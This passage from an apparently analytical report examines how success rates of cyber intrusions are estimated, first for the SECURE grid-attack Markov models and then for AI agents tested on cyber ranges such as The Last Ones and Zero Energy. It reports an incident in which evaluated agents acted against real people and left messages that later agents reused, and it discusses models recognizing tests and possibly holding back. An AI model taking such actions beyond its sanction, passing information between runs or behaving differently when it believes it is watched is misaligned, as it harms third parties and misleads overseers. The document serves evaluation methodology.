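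Replacing the experts' figures for states 6 and 8 with the emulation results, 0.435 and 0.31, lowers the chance of success per attempt from 3.9% to 1.4% and raises the mean time to about 255 hours. The mean time has to be calculated using the actual length of each step, because a 16-second step and an hour-long step each count as one step in the chain.

Against the weakest defender, the attacker's long-run ready share is 100%, which means only that the defender never removes an attacker who has got in. Pinar and colleagues mix up two of the measures and take it to mean that the attacker is certain to succeed. Outkin and colleagues found that one of the two attack variants they tested succeeded without interruption against this defender about 80% of the time. An attacker who can try forever is certain to succeed eventually against any defender in the model.

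### Detection in the ready state

The project's most prominent result from the chain came midway through SECURE, when the team had little experimental data. Using the version based on experts and literature, the team tested how better detection in each state would affect the ready share. Doubling the detection probability in the ready state, the last in the chain, from 0.5% to 1% per time step reduced the ready share sharply, while better detection in the other states had much smaller effects. Pinar and colleagues concluded that defenders would get the most for their money by looking for malware already inside the control network.

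Doubling the detection rate halves the average stay in the ready state. With the other probabilities from the nine-state table, going from 0.5% to 1% lowers the share of time an attack spends there from 67% to 50%. Outkin and colleagues explain that an attack spends most of its time in the ready state, so that is where there is usually something to detect. That holds at a detection rate of 0.5%, but at the 5% in their published table the share is only 17%. They also show a simulated attack that stays ready for at least 200 steps. The chance of such a long stay is 37% at 0.5% and about one in 28,000 at 5%, so they apparently used 0.5% for this part of the analysis. The ready state ranks first at either rate, but the size of the benefit depends on a guess about how well an intruder can hide.

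The result also applies only to the ready share. That share matters if attackers want to hold several targets ready and strike them together. But if attackers cut off power as soon as they can, better detection in the ready state comes too late. Outkin and colleagues warn that a defender who misses the attacker in that state has no later chance to stop the attack. The journal version, *Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation With MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data*, separates the difficulty of an attack from the attacker's ability to stay hidden afterward.

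The vendor data provide a counterexample. The strongest defender detected the first variant of the attack in the ready state 67% of the time and the second only 42% of the time. Yet the first variant succeeded without interruption in about 20% of attempts, versus 6% for the second, because the defender was weaker against it at some earlier steps. The same probabilities give the first variant a shorter mean time to success (27 steps versus 83) and even a higher ready share (5% versus 3%).

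### Carrying sampling error through the chain

If the two steps are independent, the chance that an attacker gets past both the traffic detector and a fast scan's detector is 0.435 × 0.31, or 13.5%. When the traffic detector is overloaded and drops packets, the chance rises to 0.628 × 0.31, or 19.5%. The overload raises the success rate of the whole attack by the same relative 44%, however likely the other steps are to succeed.

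Pinar and colleagues give these probabilities without error bars. If the estimate for step i comes from nᵢ independent runs, the relative standard error of the product P is roughly given by

(SE/P)² = Σ (1 − pᵢ) / (nᵢpᵢ)

With 100 runs of each of the two steps, the relative error is 19%, and the 95% confidence interval for the 13.5% estimate is about 9–19%. With 1,000 runs of each step, the interval narrows to 12–15%.

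Unlikely steps contribute most of the error. Suppose a team tested each of states 2 to 8 in the published chain 100 times. The interval for the attack's 3.9% chance of success would run from 2.5% to 6.2%, and the victim's decision to follow the link would account for just over half of the variance. Dividing the same 700 runs in proportion to √((1 − p)/p), where p is a step's chance of success, would cut the relative error from 24% to 19%. The link would get about 240 runs, and email delivery and command and control would get about 30 each.

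About 440 attempts at the whole attack would give as precise an estimate as 100 tests of each step. They would usually take more time, because a full attempt takes longer to set up and run, but the team would not have to assume that the steps are independent.

More runs do not reduce the uncertainty in a probability that comes from expert judgment. If experts can say only that the chance of getting past the link is between 10% and 40%, success per attempt could be anywhere from 1.6% to 6.2%. *Stochastic Simulation Techniques for Inference and Sensitivity Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2021) describes a general approach of giving each uncertain probability a distribution and calculating an interval for the attacker's chance of reaching a target. An analyst should do a separate calculation for the mean time. If success per attempt is equally likely to be 2% or 6%, the expected number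 of attempts is 33, the average of 50 and 17, rather than the 25 implied by the average success rate of 4%.

### When the steps are related

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if passing one step leaves the chance of passing the next unchanged. For two steps with probabilities p and q and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the chance of passing both is

pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

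For the traffic detector and the fast scan, a correlation of 0.3 raises the result from 13.5% to 20.4%, and a correlation of −0.3 lowers it to 6.6%. The two measured probabilities alone are compatible with any result from 0% to 31%. More separate tests of each step could not narrow that range, because the correlation can be measured only when the same attack goes through both steps.

Success at one step is likely to be positively correlated with success at the others when defenders differ in quality. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of passing each of seven steps at half of all companies and a 50% chance at the other half. The average for each step is 70%, and 0.7⁷ is 8%. But the attack succeeds 48% of the time at the weak companies and 1% at the strong ones, so its average success rate is 24%, about three times the 8% obtained by multiplying the step averages.

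This problem is acute in the vendor data. A given product may detect a technique every time or never, so the share of vendors that detected it is not the chance that one company's product raises an alarm on a particular day. The strongest defender's figures for the first attack variant imply that the number of vendors that missed a step ranged from five to 11 of the 12 across the five steps from running the code to finding the devices. Multiplying these shares gives 20%, but anywhere from zero to five of the 12 vendors could have missed all five steps, so it would be better to count those vendors directly.

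Researchers usually assume independence because the alternatives are hard to calculate. *FASHION* (2019) notes that different routes through a network often share steps, so their chances of success can be dependent. *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2015) explicitly assumes that breaking into one machine does not change the odds of breaking into a similar one, that an attacker does not improve during the attack, and that all attackers are equally skilled.

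In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) model AI-assisted attacks as a similar chain, in which the attacker has to succeed at every step. They point out that a method that works once is more likely to work again, as when an attacker moves through several machines in the same way, so they ask experts for one probability that covers every use of a tactic within an attack. This accounts for repeated use of the same tactic, but not for correlation between different tactics.

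### What the chain forgets

In the chain, the next move depends only on the current state, so neither the attacker nor the defender learns anything when a detected attacker returns to the start. Each new attempt has the same 3.9% chance of success, which gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 25 attempts. If the defender closes the attacker's route after three failed attempts, the chance falls to 11%. An attacker who learns from failure, or changes route as an AI agent might, could do better than the chain predicts.

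Outkin and colleagues discuss a defender who counts detections and changes the whole system when the count reaches a threshold. A Markov chain can represent this if each state also records the count. With counts of zero, one and two, the first eight states become 24, and a team would need probabilities for each. It would also have to test attackers who had already failed once or twice, but SECURE's emulations always started afresh.

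### When the attacker chooses

In most of SECURE's statistical work, the researchers drew uncertain inputs at random and averaged the results. That makes sense for conditions the attacker cannot control, such as how many employees are at work, but it can be badly wrong for conditions the attacker can choose or wait for.

Suppose the traffic detector drops packets 10% of the time. An attacker who strikes at a random moment has a 45% chance of getting past it (0.9 × 0.435 + 0.1 × 0.628). An attacker who can tell when the detector is overloaded, or can overload it, has a 63% chance. The 45% average is correct for the first attacker but too low for the second, and more runs would not change that.

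The choice of targets can matter even more, as the comparison of random and worst-case attacks on the 118-bus grid showed. Pinar and colleagues found the worst attack of each size by solving a nested optimization problem, in which an attacker chooses which buses to disable and the grid operator then redirects power to keep the loss as small as possible. There are about 175 million ways to choose five buses out of 118, so 1,000 random samples have about one chance in 175,000 of including the worst one. In the team's simplified model of power flow, the optimized attack gives an upper limit on the damage, however the attacker disables the buses. This limit does not include the chance that the attacker fails. The team's work on sensors considers both worst-case attacks and the chance of failure. A defender places detectors, and the attacker then picks the route most likely to evade them. In an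 invented example on a nine-bus grid, seven new sensors reduced the attacker's best chance of evading detection from 72% to 24%.

### Splitting the network

The team also calculated how to divide a utility's network into segments so that the worst attack does less damage. *A Trilevel Model for Segmentation of the Power Transmission Grid Cyber Network* (Arguello, Johnson and Gearhart, 2021) added a third decision-maker to the problem, an administrator who divides the network before the attacker moves. The attacker must go from a balancing authority, which oversees the grid, through a control center to the substations, and can enter only a fixed number of segments.

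On a nine-bus test grid, an attacker limited to five segments could enter the balancing authority, one control center and the three substations that supply all the customers. That cut off the entire load of 315 megawatts. The benefit of extra segments depended on where the administrator put them:

| Extra segments | Worst-case loss (megawatts) |
|---|---|
| One control center | 315 |
| One at each of the three levels | 315 |
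| Two control center | 225 |
| Two balancing authority | 190 |

The third option reduced the loss by 28.6%. In a similar example, Pinar and colleagues give the loss after segmentation as 215 megawatts, but their figure shows a saving of 90 megawatts, which makes the loss 225. On a larger grid with 30 buses, four extra segments reduced the worst loss by 55.7%, from 119.2 to 52.8 megawatts.

The model assumes that the attacker knows the whole system, always gets into the segments it chooses and needs the same effort for each. These assumptions suit a worst-case analysis, but the percentages don't measure how often a real attack would succeed. For example, a segment that is easy to enter adds little protection, but the model still counts it as one of the five segments the attacker can enter.

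The team then tested an optimized design on part of the synthetic Texas grid, with 100 runs before segmentation and 100 after. The malware caused smaller losses on the segmented network. But as Pinar and colleagues explain in the project's handbook, the team did not build the new segments in the emulation. It only changed the list of devices the malware could attack, to match the optimizer's worst case for each design. The runs therefore tested what happens to the grid when those devices fail, not whether the segments would have kept an attacker out.

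## How AI intrusion success rates are measured today

SECURE estimated the success of a whole attack from its separate steps. Evaluators of AI systems usually run the whole attack instead. They put an AI agent (a language model with software that lets it run commands) into an emulated network known as a cyber range, give it a goal and count how often it succeeds. Much of the public evidence from 2026 comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It has typically made about ten attempts per model on a range, so chance strongly affects the results.

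### Three ranges and their results

The Last Ones is a corporate network of about 20 machines. Its designers planted a 32-step route to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to complete the route, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version completed it six times in ten tries and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 three times, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

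Cooling Tower is a range that involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. Neither range had active defenders or penalized agents for actions that would set off alarms.

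Zero Energy is much harder. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, says the range has stronger security and no planted route. The agent had to gain administrative control of a fictional company's research systems, starting with network access but no login credentials. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that the machines ran automated protection software, but no person or AI responded to incidents. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

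| Range | Model | Successful attempts | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
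| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the Astra models refuse such work, so the rates describe the models' capabilities rather than what a member of the public could get them to do.

Two features of the Zero Energy testbed made the attack easier, and more runs would not have averaged out their effect. A network misconfiguration gave the models access to internal services that should have taken work to reach. AISI had also turned off a set of Windows protections because they worked poorly on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. The disabled protections are an emulation artifact in the Sandia team's sense, because a company with physical computers could have left them on.

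Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable view of the models' general ability, because better software or a larger budget might take them further. But the result isn't a floor for their success rate on Zero Energy as its designers intended it, which could be lower. For the next version, AISI plans to measure breaking in and moving around inside the network as separate tasks, each with its own starting position.

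### Intervals for small counts

The intervals in the table come from a method named after the statistician Edwin Wilson. For k successes in n attempts, let p̂ = k/n. The interval is

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√((p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n))/n)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. AI researchers use the same formula elsewhere, for instance in *CogniLoad* (2025), a test of reasoning. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the center is 0.356 and the interval extends 0.248 either side, from 11% to 60%.

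The more familiar formula, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives 2% to 58% for the same data. It is unreliable near 0% and 100%. After 12 successes in 12 attempts, it gives an interval of zero width, which implies that the model never fails. If a model's true success rate is 90%, it has a 35% chance of succeeding in all of ten attempts, and the familiar interval will then miss the true rate. With ten attempts, Wilson's interval misses it only 7% of the time.

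When every attempt fails, an evaluator usually wants only an upper limit. If the success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is 26% for ten attempts. (The table has 28% for Opus 4.6 because its intervals are two-sided.) The limit is 45% after five attempts and 22% after 12, so a statement that a model "failed every attempt" means little without the number of attempts.

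By the same reasoning, 12 successes in 12 attempts rule out a success rate below 78%, but a model that fails one time in ten would still have a 28% chance of a perfect score. Thesis9 reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Leaving that run out is fair if the fault really had nothing to do with the agent's actions. If it had counted as a failure, the interval would run from 65% to 99%.

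These counts are too small for most comparisons between models. If both versions of Mythos Preview had the same true success rate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the jump from 3 to 6 successes 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. AISI would have needed about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%.

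Time may be a tighter limit on the number of attempts than money. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 at about $85. A hundred attempts would cost about $8,500, and 30 successes among them would narrow the interval to 22–40%. But when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, from 10 to 13 November, the median run took 15.4 hours. Twelve runs of that length don't fit into four days one after another, so at least some must have overlapped.

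### One attempt, many attempts and partial progress

Evaluators summarize attempts in several ways, and the results can look very different. The success rate per attempt is the simplest. An attacker who can try repeatedly may care more about the chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts, which for independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 3 | At least one success in 10 |
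|---|---|---|
| 11% | 30% | 69% |
| 30% | 66% | 97% |
| 60% | 94% | 99.99% |

The first and last rows show the ends of the interval for 3 successes in 10. Even the lowest rate in that interval should worry someone planning a defense against a persistent attacker.

Ten failures in ten attempts are weak evidence that a persistent attacker would fail. If the true success rate is 26%, the upper limit after ten failures, the chance of at least one success in the next ten attempts is 95%. To show that the attacker would probably fail, an evaluator needs to run many more attempts than the attacker will make. Showing with 95% confidence that ten attempts have at most a 10% chance of producing a success would take about 285 attempts, all of them failures.

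The formula also assumes every attempt has the same chance of success. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time on half of all networks and never on the other half. Its average success rate is 30%, but its chance of breaking into a given company in ten tries is 50%, while the formula gives 97%. Ten attempts on a single range can't distinguish this agent from one with a 30% chance on every network.

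Some safety thresholds depend on whether a model can do something at all. OpenAI places a model in "Critical", its highest category of cyber risk, if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a general goal. A model also qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems. Neither criterion specifies a success rate. AISI believes the Zero Energy results support OpenAI's decision to rate the Astra models "Critical", and a handful of successes would arguably have been enough to support it. The success rate matters more for estimating how much harm to expect.

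Average progress is useful when no model finishes, but it can mislead. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, and Opus 4.6 an average of 16. Mythos Preview's ten attempts total 220 steps, and its three complete attacks account for 96 of them. The other seven attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6, so most of the gap between the models comes from the three complete attacks. An average of 22 out of 32 also doesn't mean that the agent was 69% of the way to success, since one hard step can stop an agent that has passed 20 easy ones. AISI adds that an agent may stall because it can't perform a particular step or because it loses track of a long plan, and that you can't tell which from the number of steps.

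Models that always succeed can still be compared by time and cost. The median cost of a run on Zero Energy was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, whose median time was 42.6 hours. News reports emphasized GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The fastest of 12 runs is a poor summary because the shortest time tends to fall as the number of runs grows.

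These times also show how much a success rate depends on the limit the evaluator sets. At least six of GPT-6 Astra's 11 runs took 42.6 hours or longer. If AISI had stopped every run after 40 hours, the model's success rate would have been at most 5 in 11, or 45%, instead of 100%. Evaluators could avoid this problem by plotting the share of runs that have succeeded by each time or token count, and they already record the data they need.

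Cost estimates need the same care. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that successful runs were much cheaper with that model than with GPT-5.6 Sol, but failed runs cost money too. If each attempt costs $85 and 30% succeed, a success costs $283 on average. With an interval of 11% to 60% for the success rate, that average could be from about $140 to $790.

### Bands that are not confidence intervals

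AISI's charts for The Last Ones show average steps against tokens used, with a shaded band from the worst run to the best. Adding runs can only widen this band or leave it unchanged. Readers can easily mistake it for a confidence interval for the average, which narrows as runs accumulate.

The chance that another run would fall inside the band is at least (n − 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of runs. That is 82% for ten runs, 67% for five and 50% for three. In the April chart, AISI ran three of the models 15 times each up to 10 million tokens but only five times each beyond that. A band based on fewer runs is likely to be narrower, so these models may look more consistent at large budgets than they are. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which introduces a set of ranges open to other researchers, also draws bands from best to worst, with three runs at each budget.

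Proper intervals are more common for narrower tests. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) gave 95% confidence intervals for results on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit.

### Statistics for AI evaluations

Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) applied standard survey statistics to tests of language models. Miller treated the questions in a test as a sample from a larger pool and calculated standard errors with the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent results roughly follow a normal distribution. This method works for a test with thousands of questions.

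Confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem work badly for ten attempts on a cyber range. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), by Sam Bowyer and colleagues, advises against them for fewer than a few hundred data points. In its simulated comparisons of two models, these intervals contained the true difference far less often than they should have when samples were small. Bayesian intervals did well at every sample size. *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) also takes a Bayesian approach to tests with few samples.

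A Bayesian analysis starts with a probability distribution for the unknown success rate and updates it with the data. If every rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible beforehand, 3 successes in 10 attempts give a 95% interval of 11% to 61%, almost the same as the Wilson interval. The approach is more useful for comparisons. With the same starting assumption for both versions of Mythos Preview, there is a 90% probability that the newer one has the higher success rate on The Last Ones.

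The p-value of 0.37 does not contradict this, because it measures something different. The 90% is the probability that the newer version is better, under an assumption that rules out exact equality. A reader who already thought the two versions were probably much alike should put that probability lower. The size of the improvement is also very uncertain and could be anything from slightly below zero to about 60 percentage points.

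Repeated attempts at a few tasks can also make a success rate look more precise than it is. AISI's July comparison used 70 short tasks with five attempts at each, but only eight of the tasks were at expert level. Suppose a model succeeds in 20 of the 40 expert-level attempts. If all 40 were independent, the interval for its success rate on expert tasks in general would be 35–65%. But if the model always solves four of the tasks and never solves the other four, there are only eight independent results, and the interval is 22–78%.

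Hierarchical Bayesian models handle this by estimating the variation between tasks and between attempts together. AISI researchers published a framework for such models, HiBayES, in 2025. These models also pull the estimate for each task toward the average of similar tasks, most strongly for tasks with few attempts. But they need enough tasks to estimate how much tasks differ. Three ranges are hardly enough, just as two emulation platforms were too few to estimate how much emulators vary. AISI treats its comparison of models on ranges as weaker evidence than its comparison on short tasks because it has fewer ranges.

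### What varies between attempts and laboratories

A language model normally samples each token at random from a set of likely ones. Two attempts with identical instructions can therefore diverge within a few commands, and over a run of tens of millions of tokens, a small early difference may determine whether the agent breaks in. This run-to-run variability adds to the variation that the emulation produces. *AgentCyberRange* lists instability across repeated runs among the main weaknesses of the systems it tested.

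The software around the model, called a harness, determines which tools the agent has, how it keeps notes and what happens when a command fails. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the consulting firm tested the models on breaking into a live network, only Claude Mythos finished. An inexpensive harness then closed the gap. The original ranking had evidently measured the models in combination with one particular harness, so two laboratories that report different success rates for the same model may both be right if they use different harnesses.

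Token budgets also affect measured success rates. Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected more tokens to help, so its 3 successes in 10 are a result for that budget. Laboratories also have to decide how to count refusals. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), occasionally refused one of the short tasks, AISI tried again. Retrying suits a measure of capability, but a laboratory that counted each refusal as a failure would report a lower rate.

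The state of the range can change between attempts. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 evaluation with 122 runs, seven models and two ranges, in which agents with internet access acted against real people and organizations. One agent left messages on a public website with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them, so their attempts did not start afresh. A similar error occurred in the Sandia and Texas A&M comparison, where a detector that kept running carried counts from one trial into the next, though here the agents themselves carried the information over.

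Such links also affect the incident's statistics. Ten of the 122 runs involved unsanctioned actions, and nine of those were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for that model's rate would be 11–35%. But AISI traced most of the actions to a single sustained line of activity, so the 43 runs contain less information than 43 independent ones, and the true interval is wider. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear unsolvable within the intended limits. Analysts should report those runs separately because they measured behavior on a different task.

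After the incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and changes to evaluation design. The Zero Energy runs had no internet access. Without it, an agent can't download tools or look up recent flaws, so success rates from before and after the change are not directly comparable, even for the same model on the same range.

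The choice of target may affect the measured success rate most. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Older vulnerabilities may be easier, or the model may have learned about them in training. A laboratory could therefore greatly change the success rate it reports by changing the mix of old and new flaws. Zero Energy's software lacked security updates from September 2026 onward, and the network had no cloud services, real users or accumulated old systems. Real companies' networks give an attacker more ways in, but also more to search.

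The largest gap is in measuring how agents perform against defenders. *AgentCyberRange* found in June 2026 that agents set off decoys and left warning signs when a range had defenses, and concluded that they could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish. The Zero Energy results have made that conclusion out of date for a network where nobody responds to alarms. They don't show whether the Astra models could have avoided a security team, because the test didn't include one.

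### When a model recognizes a test

Evaluators have reported that recent AI models sometimes write, while working on a task, that it looks like a test. If a model behaves differently as a result than it would on a real network, the measured success rate has a model-form error, even if the emulation reproduces every machine correctly.

The error could make measured success rates too low or too high. A model might hold back to appear less capable, or it might attack more freely because it believes no real person can be harmed. AISI's investigation of the July incident found mixed evidence and could not establish when the agent understood that its actions affected the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. The size and direction of the effect on success rates are unknown.

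It is still possible to put limits on the error. Suppose the model recognizes the test in a share q of attempts and succeeds at rate p₁ in those and p₂ in the rest. The measured rate is

qp₁ + (1 − q)p₂

and an evaluator who wants to know how the model behaves when it takes the network for real needs p₂. If the measured rate is 30% and q is 20%, p₂ could be anywhere from 12.5% (if the model always succeeds when it recognizes the test) to 37.5% (if it never does). If q is 50%, the range is 0% to 60%. These limits would remain after a million attempts. They also assume that the model would do equally well in all attempts if it never recognized a test, which may be false if the easiest ranges are also the most artificial.

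Evaluators can estimate q by searching the agent's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. This count is a minimum, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. They can also run the same range in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one without, and compare the success rates. When success rates are near 30%, detecting a 10-point difference with 80% probability would take about 360 attempts on each version.

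## Which SECURE methods carry over to AI intrusion tests

No published study appears to have run AI agents in an emulated network and applied SECURE's full set of error checks to the results. Sandia's resilience project that followed SECURE, which Thorpe and colleagues reported in 2025, used a conventional worm as its attacker. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) describes an AI agent, ALOHA, that reconstructs complex attacks in minutes instead of weeks, but it is meant to help defenders prepare, not to estimate a success rate. Some recent papers on AI agents use one or two of the same statistical ideas. Judgments about whether a method carries over therefore rest mostly on what it requires and whether an AI intrusion test can supply it.

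### Replicates and range variants

Replication carries over best, because it requires only a cyber range that the evaluator can reset. Tests of AI agents need it at least as much as tests of SECURE's scanner did. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the run chosen. Some of the variation remained even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words.

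Variants of the range can serve as design points. They might differ in their software, layout or number of machines. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at each of five variants and succeeds in 30% of them on average, and that its true success rate varies between variants with a standard deviation of 20 points. Then V, the variance between variants, is 0.04. The variance between attempts at the same variant is, on average,

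0.30 × 0.70 − 0.04 = 0.17

and the standard error is given by

SE² = (0.04 + 0.17/10) / 5 = 0.0114

which makes it 0.107, or 10.7 points. An analyst who treated the 50 attempts as independent would calculate √(0.30 × 0.70/50), or 6.5 points. That smaller figure would be correct if each attempt had used a different variant:

| Variants | Attempts at each | Total attempts | Standard error (points) |
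|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 10.7 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 8.6 |
| 25 | 2 | 50 | 7.1 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 6.5 |

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) derives the same formula for AI agents in general. In its simulation, an agent made 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks, with success rates between 0% and 100%. The correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points, but pooling all 400 attempts gave 2.5.

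The analyst can avoid this mistake without knowing the two variances. When every variant gets the same number of attempts, the analyst can calculate a success rate for each variant, then divide the standard deviation of those rates by the square root of the number of variants. The resulting standard error includes both sources of scatter. But five variants give a poor estimate of a standard deviation, so the 95% interval has to extend about 2.8 standard errors either side of the average instead of two. In the example, it would run from about 0% to 60%.

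Building variants used to take a lot of work, which favored many attempts at a few ranges. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automated that work. Its AI agents attacked 239 known vulnerabilities one at a time, recorded what access each one gave an attacker, and joined compatible ones into chains of three. The researchers accepted a range only after an agent had completed its chain. This produced 1,148 ranges, with each of 287 different chains placed in four networks of roughly 7, 12, 31 and 50 visible machines. Setting up and checking took an average of 16 minutes per candidate, or 26 minutes per accepted range, while the best agent's median attempt took 45 minutes. With those times and the variances in the example, the fastest plan is one or two attempts per range.

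Jiang and colleagues made one attempt per range. Their best agent, based on the open-weight model Kimi K3, succeeded in 55.7% of the 1,148 ranges. If all the results were independent, the standard error would be 1.5 points. But the four versions of a chain share the same vulnerabilities, and if they always had the same outcome, the standard error would be 2.9 points. The true standard error is probably between the two.

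Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, instead had each of four models attack the same deliberately insecure server 100 times. The models fully exploited it in 25, 56, 61 and 85 of their 100 attempts. This design measures each model's success rate on that server to within about 10 percentage points and clearly shows that the best and worst models differ there. It provides no estimate of V, so it can't show how either model would do on another server.

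The noise study that Thorpe and colleagues recommend also carries over, with an added step to separate the range's run-to-run variability from the agent's. An evaluator can record the commands from one successful attack and replay them many times without the model. The replay script has to look up any details that change with each reset, such as a temporary password. If the replay still fails sometimes, the range itself is unstable.

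### Overload checks when attempts run in parallel

SECURE's overload test is likely to be useful because long attempts push evaluators to run many at once, and there is evidence that crowding can slow the agent's tools or make commands time out. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) examined Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Parallel attempts shared a network connection, which slowed the downloads that nearly every task needed and used up the agents' time. Removing the limits on time and memory raised success rates by about 5 to 10 points, mostly on a few tasks that had kept timing out.

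Overloaded hosts could make an attacker look better or worse than it is in an intrusion test. In SECURE, they delayed the defender's alarm, which made the attacker look stealthier. An overloaded host also slows an AI agent, which makes the agent look less capable if the test has a time limit. If the test limits tokens instead, slow tools don't directly use up the agent's allowance, but a command that times out may lead it to use tokens on retries or abandon a route that would have worked.

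SECURE mostly monitored processor load, but memory may matter more for AI agents. *AgentCgroup* (2026) measured coding agents whose memory use peaked at 2 to 4 gigabytes each, so a host with 128 gigabytes could hold 32 to 64 of them at their peaks. The processor was then less than 36% busy. Almost all sudden jumps in memory use came while an agent was using a tool, and it could change by 2.9 gigabytes within a second. Readings every five or ten seconds, as in SECURE's command-and-control study, could easily miss such a jump.

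For each attempt, an evaluator should log which host it ran on, how many other attempts were running there, the peak memory use, and how long virtual machines waited for the processor. The log should also include how long each command and each model reply took, all retries and timeouts, and the reason the attempt ended. Erdem's study shows why the last item matters. An early draft counted some failures as refusals by the models, but the full logs showed that they were faults in the services he used to reach the models.

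The limits for these readings have to be set separately for each combination of range, host and agent, as SECURE did for its two scenarios. Replacing the model could also shift them, because a faster model issues more commands per minute and another may use tools that need more memory. Finding the overload point from the success rate would take many runs, because detecting a drop from 30% to 20% with 80% probability requires about 290 attempts at each level of crowding. Replaying a recorded attack and timing its commands needs no model and should reveal a slowdown with far fewer runs.

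How evaluators treat broken attempts can change the result more than the overload does. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) analyzed Terminal-Bench results and excluded about 27% of all attempts because of infrastructure failures. If half of the remaining attempts had succeeded, the success rate for all attempts could be anywhere from 36.5% to 63.5%. That range is too wide if most of the failures happened before the agent began, because those failures can't depend on what the agent did.

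*InfraBench* (2026), a test of agents that manage computer infrastructure, has a sensible rule based on this distinction. The evaluators retry anything that fails during setup. Once the agent has started, they score the attempt even if it times out or the agent breaks the network, so an agent can't earn a second try by damaging its surroundings. The same rule suits intrusion tests, since an attacker who crashes the target by mistake has usually failed. But if a host runs short of memory because of other attempts, the rule would be unfair to the agent, and the evaluator should repeat the whole batch with fewer attempts running at once. It is also better to score timeouts by what the agent had achieved than to count them all as failures, since 11.8% of scored timeouts in the Terminal-Bench analysis had completed the task.

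### A second site, physical machines and real networks

Running the same test at a second laboratory also carries over. The Sandia and Texas A&M teams first matched results from a version of their scan with no randomness, then added the random parts. Two AI laboratories could similarly replay one recorded attack at both sites before running an agent. If the replay gives different results, the ranges differ. If it gives the same results but the agents' success rates differ, the likely causes are the harness, the model's settings or chance.

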